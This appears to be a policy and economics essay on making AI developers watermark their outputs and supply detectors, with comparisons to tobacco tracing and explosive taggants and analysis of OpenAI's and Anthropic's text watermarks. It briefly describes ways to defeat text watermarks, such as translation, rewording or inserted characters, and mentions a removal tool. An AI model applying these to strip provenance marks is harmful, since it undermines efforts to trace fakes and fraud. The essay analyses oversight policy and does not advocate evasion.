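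Cigarette manufacturers had a real conflict of interest over smuggling, because they get paid for a packet whether or not anyone later pays the tax, and cheap smuggled cigarettes encourage people to smoke. In 2004, Philip Morris International agreed to pay the EU about $1.25 billion to end a dispute over smuggling, without admitting liability. In 2008, two of Canada's largest cigarette companies pleaded guilty to offences connected with smuggling and agreed to pay up to C$1.15 billion in fines and settlements.

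Philip Morris then developed its own tracing system, Codentify, and licensed it for free to its main competitors, which promoted it to governments. Critics objected that an investigator who suspected a manufacturer would have to rely on that manufacturer's codes and records. If the manufacturer left a batch out of the system, the records would not show it.

Progress since then has been slow. According to the WHO FCTC's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products Overview* (2018), governments had five years to establish an international tracing regime. That period ended in September 2023. In its February briefing *Tracking and Tracing Systems* (2024), GATC, an alliance of anti-tobacco groups, was still welcoming a proposed interim solution for sharing information between countries.

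States have also found it hard to keep the tobacco industry out of tracking systems. In the EU's system, which started in 2019, independent bodies issue the codes, but manufacturers pay the companies that store much of the data and choose them, subject to official approval. ITSA, a trade association for makers of tax stamps, wants states to run the databases. Its members could profit from that, but the same concern about contact with the industry appears in the treaty.

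There is little evidence yet of how much smuggling the treaty has prevented. Génération Sans Tabac cites an estimate that eliminating illicit cigarettes in 36 countries would raise cigarette tax revenue by 11.2% and reduce smoking by 1.9%. Those gains would require ending the illicit trade completely, which tracing alone is unlikely to achieve.

AI developers don't have the tobacco industry's record, and their conflict of interest is weaker. A voice company earns little from any one fraud and may lose customers over a scandal. Banning developers from running detectors would also waste their expertise. But the reasoning behind the tobacco rule applies when somebody disputes a result or the company is under suspicion. In those cases, the company shouldn't be the only one that can examine the evidence, test the error rates or hear the appeal.

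Governments should not trace AI-assisted texts the way they trace cigarette packets. A state that could trace every such text would learn who had written anonymously against it, a risk that does not arise from tracking the cigarette trade. For AI, detection has to be independent of the government as well as the industry, a requirement the tobacco treaty had no reason to include.

### How far the precedents apply

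Unlike a pill or a stick of Semtex, which can be used only once, a recording can be copied for free. Collection is therefore almost pointless, because a million more copies can be made from one that was missed. Free copying makes marking more attractive, though, since a watermark that survives copying is present in every copy at no extra cost.

AI marks often don't survive ordinary handling. Moulding a plastic explosive into a new shape doesn't remove its detection agent, but posting a picture can delete its metadata, and cleaning up the sound of a call can erase an audio watermark. So while an inspector who finds newly made plastic explosive without the agent has good evidence that somebody broke the law, a missing mark on a recording doesn't show that anyone did.

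Most of these products also aren't used to express ideas. A requirement to mark explosives doesn't interfere with anyone's speech, and a distributor that wrongly stops an order does harm but doesn't censor anyone. Printers are the most similar to AI in this respect, which helps explain why their marks raised the strongest privacy objection.

Finally, different developers' outputs get mixed together, sometimes in a single video. Electronics producers have divided shared costs by market share, and AI developers could fairly fund a detector the same way. But market share is a poor basis for deciding who should compensate a particular victim, because it doesn't show whose model produced the harmful output.

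The precedents strongly support a duty to mark outputs where the technology works, and a duty to supply detectors that outsiders can test. There is also good support for having developers monitor their own records and respond to reports of harm. None of these industries has to search everywhere its products might end up. The electronics schemes suggest that developers could help pay for the labelling work that platforms do. The opioid settlements are the best precedent for holding companies responsible for harm, but those companies had records of who was buying their products and in what quantities. A developer that sells a voice generator to five million people usually knows much less about what they will do with it.

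## How the duty changes what developers invest in

Most of the companies in those industries acted because a law, a treaty or a lawsuit made them. A developer under no such pressure has to decide whether marking its outputs is good business. Adding the mark costs very little, but some customers don't want anyone to be able to tell that they used AI, and they can move to a rival that doesn't mark. Most of the benefit goes to strangers. Fábrega and colleagues therefore doubt that marking suits developers' business interests and expect it to lose out to other priorities unless someone outside the company insists on it.

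### The watermark OpenAI held back

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI to work on AI safety, proposed a text watermark in 2022. In August 2024, Deepa Seetharaman and Matt Barnum of The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a working version but hadn't released it. According to the opening of their article, reproduced by OODA Loop, people at the company had argued about the tool for roughly two years, and it had been ready for about one. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one of them said. Employees wavered between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users.

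OpenAI had asked the public and its customers about the idea in April 2023. Willison (2024), a software developer, quotes the article's figures. People worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69% thought cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

Some retellings dropped the important condition about a rival. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reported only that almost 30% would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI introduced watermarks. This suggests that these users objected to any watermark, when many might have stayed if every chatbot had one. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) kept the condition and asked whether this was a collective action problem, in which each firm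 would accept watermarks if the others did but none wants to go first.

OpenAI gave its own reasons in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It had put images, audio and video first because people widely considered them riskier. It said the text watermark was highly accurate and survived paraphrasing, but anyone could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI also worried about false positives and about stigmatising non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write. It said it was still considering the method, so to call it scrapped is too strong. The update mentions neither the survey nor the risk of losing customers.

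These are good reasons, and later evidence supports most of them, but they were just as good in October 2026, when OpenAI announced a text watermark after all. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents the watermark as a response to the AI Act. Rijo reports that the company turned it on only for eligible users in the EU and said it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch". A firm might limit a launch this way because it feared losing customers to rivals that don't watermark their text, or because it was cautious about an immature technology. The timing shows that the law mattered, but not what OpenAI's motives were.

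No law required OpenAI to mark images when it began doing so. In July 2023, it and six other companies promised the White House that they would develop ways to mark audio and visual content, but the promise did not cover text. By early 2024, OpenAI was attaching signed metadata to all its DALL·E 3 images, more than two years before the European duty began. The likely reason for treating images and text differently is that few people claim to have made their AI images themselves, while many submit a chatbot's prose as their own.

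Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, even though no law required it. But it kept the detection key private, so no teacher or client could use the watermark against a Gemini user. Customers fear getting caught, which requires a detector as well as a watermark. A developer should therefore lose few customers if it only has to mark its text, but it could lose more if it also has to supply a detector. This gives firms a commercial reason to restrict their text detectors, in addition to the concerns about false accusations that they cite publicly.

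### The customers who left Claude

Claude's watermark produced the first large public reaction. Within days of Anthropic's announcement in August 2026, dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions, and Business Insider interviewed four of them. 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026) retells how Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, cancelled a plan that costs at least $100 a month. He was moving to xAI's Grok and the coding tool Cursor. He feared the mark would stay on his own writing even if Claude had only translated it or checked the spelling.

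Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* notes that other users didn't want clients or teachers who expected human work to find out they had used AI. One person outside the EU asked why text from a subscription they paid for should carry a watermark because of a European law.

Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* concedes that the frustrated users have a point, because a mark doesn't show whether they did anything wrong. If employers and universities treat every mark as proof of cheating, honest customers will also want to avoid marks, and a developer that adds them will lose more business.

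Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no overall increase in cancellations. Outsiders can't check this, but the visible losses were tiny. If 100 people each dropped a $100-a-month plan, Anthropic would lose $120,000 a year. 鉅亨網's *退訂潮？Claude Code增速自逾600%驟降至5.2% 後續留存率才是關鍵* (2026) put the annualised revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at about $15.1 billion, so the loss would be less than 0.001% of that.

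The same article links a sharp slowdown in Claude Code's growth partly to the watermark. Its figures stop on 10 August, when the complaints had barely started, so they can't show this effect. It also mentions new usage limits and competition from OpenAI's Codex, which are more plausible causes.

Many more people showed interest in removing the mark than cancelled their plans. Nemecek and colleagues report that a removal tool on GitHub, a site for sharing software, collected more than 10,000 stars within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. A star is a free bookmark, so it is weaker evidence about a customer than a cancelled plan. Many of the complaints were that the mark damaged quality. Tests of the published method mostly don't support this, but a mistaken belief can still drive customers away.

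In August, Anthropic marked its text and ChatGPT didn't, which was close to the situation OpenAI had described in its survey. Far fewer than 30% of Anthropic's customers seem to have reacted. People often threaten to leave a service and then stay. But the survey asked about using ChatGPT less, which people can do without cancelling, and a large company with an annual contract may not leave until the contract ends. The measured loss is small so far, but the measurements cover only the first few weeks.

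### A small model of the choice

These numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives. A firm has revenue of 100. If it alone marks its outputs, it loses 5 to rivals. If every firm has to mark, it loses only 1, because some people use AI less or run an unmarked open-weight model. Marking also saves it 2, because it has fewer scandals and can keep its own outputs out of its training data.

| Situation | Revenue lost | Saving | Result |
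|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody marks | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The firm marks alone | 5 | 2 | 97 |
| Every firm must mark | 1 | 2 | 101 |

The firm won't mark its outputs if other firms don't, but it would prefer a common rule to no rule. So a company could reasonably hold back a watermark for years and then sign a code that requires one. A loss of 5 would fit OpenAI's survey if the 30% of users who said they would use ChatGPT less cut their spending by a sixth.

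A voluntary agreement between the firms might not last. Suppose a firm that secretly stopped marking while its rivals continued would win some of their customers and end up with 103. Each firm prefers 101 to 100, but each could gain 2 more by cheating. The expected penalty has to be more than 2 to prevent this. The EU's maximum fine for a large company is 3% of turnover, or 3 in this model, so the chance of receiving the maximum fine would have to exceed two-thirds. That may be realistic for a famous chatbot, since an authority can generate some text and run it through the company's detector, but not for an obscure voice service that no regulator has tested.

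The result also assumes that a firm loses more than 2 if it is the only one to mark its outputs. If Claude's customers are typical, the true loss may be smaller, in which case some firms would mark their outputs without a rule.

The saving of 2 is also uncertain. A firm's own watermark helps it filter only its own text out of its training data, so the benefit should grow if all firms mark their text and share their detectors. Many developers also deliberately train models on synthetic data, meaning data that another AI system generated, and watermarks can interfere with this training. Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) warn in *Transparency as Architecture* that a model may learn the watermark as if it were part of the content. They suggest that suppliers keep two versions of each dataset, with machine-readable marks removed from the one used for training, but this means more data to store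 and manage. They probably overstate the burden, because they read Article 50(2) as requiring a notice for people as well as a machine-readable mark. The European Commission does not read it that way.

### When a better detector costs more

Liability can make a firm want a bad detector. Suppose a firm's customers use its outputs to cause harm of 20 a year, and courts make the firm pay for the harm whenever its detector can trace the output to it. The firm can expect to pay 6 a year if the detector recognises 30% of the harmful outputs, and 18 if it recognises 90%. Even if the technology is free, the better detector costs the firm an extra 12 a year, which is far more than marking its outputs could save it in reputation.

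A good detector should also prevent some harm by exposing fakes early. But the firm would benefit only if total harm fell from 20 to less than 6.7, because 90% of 6.7 is about 6. That is a large reduction to expect from a detector, since many people still believe a fake after a warning.

The law could change the firm's choice in several ways:

- It could penalise weak detectors. The expected penalty for failing an independent test would have to be more than 12.
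- It could reward good ones. If a firm with a 90% detector paid less than a third of the normal damages, its bill would fall below 6. A safe harbour is a stronger version of this.
- It could scale damages to the chance of escaping them. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell proposed this general approach in *Punitive Damages* (1998). Each victim's damages would be divided by the detection rate, so the expected bill would be 20 with either detector.

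Scaling the damages would make the firm pay for all the harm its customers do, which is too harsh when someone else planned the fraud. Combining modest penalties with reduced damages seems better. Both require someone independent to measure how well the detector works.

Formal models of similar problems support this. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico's *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000) considers companies that avoid checking themselves for pollution because regulators could use the findings against them. The paper shows that fines can correct this incentive if they depend on how hard the company looked. Regulators usually can't observe that effort, so the paper also examines substitutes, such as whether the company reported the violation itself. An AI regulator has an easier task, because a laboratory can feed a detector thousands of known outputs and count how many the detector identifies.

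Polinsky and Shavell found in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) that firms may choose to learn less about their products' dangers if they must publish whatever they learn. A rule that developers publish their detectors' error rates could similarly discourage them from testing on difficult material, such as noisy phone recordings. This is another reason for outsiders to choose the tests.

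A strong detector can also make prevention profitable. Suppose the firm could halve the harm by refusing to clone politicians' voices, at a cost of 4 in lost sales. With the weak detector, refusing would cut its bill from 6 to 3, which is less than it would lose in sales. With the strong detector, refusing would cut the bill from 18 to 9, leaving the firm 5 better off. A standard for detectors could therefore change how much the firm spends on preventing misuse, as well as on watermarks. It could also lead the firm to refuse harmless parodies.

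All of this is prediction. Victims currently can't recover damages in court for most harm from fakes, so a good detector may add almost nothing to a developer's legal costs, and there is no public evidence that any developer has weakened its detector to avoid claims. OpenAI even published unflattering results for its text watermark. Rijo reports that detection fell to 17% after somebody changed a quarter of the words. Publishing such figures could also help developers keep expectations low, since the law requires only what is feasible.

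### Safety work that is harder to measure

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) explains how rewarding one task can damage another. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend less time on things tests measure badly, such as curiosity. This happens when the tasks compete for the same time and attention. If one task makes the other easier, rewarding it can improve both.

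A regulator can measure a detector's error rates fairly easily, but measuring whether a model would deceive the people testing it is much harder. Suppose a developer has 50 safety staff, five of whom work on marks and detectors, and a strict new standard requires 15 people on that work. Moving ten of the other 45 across would cut the staff for other safety work by 22%, while hiring ten new people would avoid that cut.

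Marking probably takes little away from other safety work. Google has published the software for its text-marking method, and Rijo reports that OpenAI plans to release its own method as open source. Most engineers who design image watermarks wouldn't otherwise be studying deceptive models. Aaronson is an exception, since he went to OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety and spent much of his time there on watermarking. But he was one person, and the research is now public, so other firms don't need to repeat it.

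A duty to search, by contrast, could require 42 people to review one developer's false matches on YouTube, almost as many as this imaginary firm's entire safety staff. The reviewers wouldn't need the same skills as the safety staff, but a firm with a fixed budget might pay their salaries by cutting something that no regulator was measuring.

Detection work can also serve other safety aims. Tom Sander, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the watermark. They could detect these traces with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The traces are a nuisance for anyone who wants clean synthetic data, but a developer could use them to discover that a rival had copied its model by training on its answers. Such a copy may lack the original's safeguards.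 Staff who investigate reported fakes will also learn how people misuse the system, which should help the developer decide which requests the system should refuse.

Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests keeping rewards for the measurable task fairly weak when other important work can't be measured. This supports moderate penalties for bad detectors, and weighs against making detection the main test of whether a developer is responsible. Developers don't generally publish their safety spending by task, so it is unknown whether detection is already drawing effort from other safety work. Regulators could find out by asking developers for staff numbers from before and after the rules took effect.

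### Small firms and national borders

Marking costs roughly the same per item for every firm. Anthropic says its watermark has a negligible effect on speed and needs no extra tokens, so the price of using Claude doesn't change. The company gives no figure for the fixed costs, which include building the detector, protecting the keys and paying lawyers. These costs are a much greater burden for small firms. If they came to $500,000 a year, a start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend a tenth of it on them, while a developer with $20 billion would spend 0.0025%.

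In the illustrative model, a common rule is worth 1% of revenue to each developer. The large developer would gain $200 million before paying its fixed costs. The start-up would gain $50,000 but end up $450,000 worse off after paying its own. Large firms may therefore support a rule partly because it burdens their smaller competitors.

Evidence from European data protection law suggests that such costs can matter. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues found that the law drove about a third of available apps out of Google's app store and that the number of new apps fell by half. Data protection rules affect almost everything an app does with information about its users, so a duty to mark outputs should have a far smaller effect.

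Start-ups that build on another firm's model can often avoid most of the expense. For example, a start-up that switches on OpenAI's text watermark doesn't need its own, but it depends on OpenAI's detector. The savings give start-ups another reason to build on a large company's model, unless smaller model developers can join a shared detector.

Exempting small firms, as California does, spares them the burden but can distort how firms grow. In France, many labour rules begin at 50 employees, and an unusual number of companies have 49. An AI company is unlikely to turn users away to stay below California's limit of one million, but it might divide its service into several brands to keep each one under the limit.

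A developer couldn't avoid the European duty by moving its headquarters, but it could withdraw from the European market or delay its products there. Meta said in 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal model in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty, though data protection was the main issue. Marking outputs costs too little to justify withdrawal or delay on its own.

It is easier to mark only what European customers generate, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it lacks "a durable way to scope it by region", and it says it will keep evaluating other approaches. So the European rule currently affects Claude users in Texas because of a technical problem, and may stop affecting them once Anthropic solves that problem.

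This difference creates a natural experiment. Since OpenAI's rollout, both companies have had to mark text in the EU, while in the United States Claude's text carries a mark and ChatGPT's normally doesn't. If customers mind having their text marked when a rival's text isn't, Claude should lose more market share to ChatGPT in the United States than in Europe. Sales data could test this far better than posts on X, if the comparison accounted for new models and price changes.

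### What developers did before and after the deadline

In the best count from before the AI Act's marking duty took effect, Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used AI image generators in 2025. They found that only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and only 18% adequately labelled deepfakes for viewers. The Act was already law, but most providers apparently saw no need to comply early.

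Before August 2026, Google marked its chatbot's text, but Anthropic and OpenAI didn't. Now all three do, at least in Europe, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they are complying with the Act. Axios described the moves as a "regulatory-driven turn". Technology regulation rarely has such a clear effect, though these are three very large companies. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) also covers the major developers, and adoption among small image and voice services could still be low.

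Signatures to the EU's Code don't show how many developers have marks that work. The Code had about 190 signatories by the August deadline and has gained more since, but most did not sign the part on marking. Even a firm that is clearly trying may have gaps in its marking. Anthropic warns that text from one older model, Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

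Nemecek and colleagues fear that watermarking will become a "compliance ritual", in which firms add marks because the law requires them and nobody finds out whether they work. Today's text watermarks show some signs of this. Few people are allowed to use the detectors, and the published error rates come from the companies themselves. But an honest firm with a new and unreliable technology would look much the same at this stage, so a better test is whether performance improves. If in 2028 OpenAI's detector still finds only 17% of texts that have had a quarter of their words changed, and independent researchers can do much better, it will be fair to conclude that the company is adding marks only to satisfy the law.
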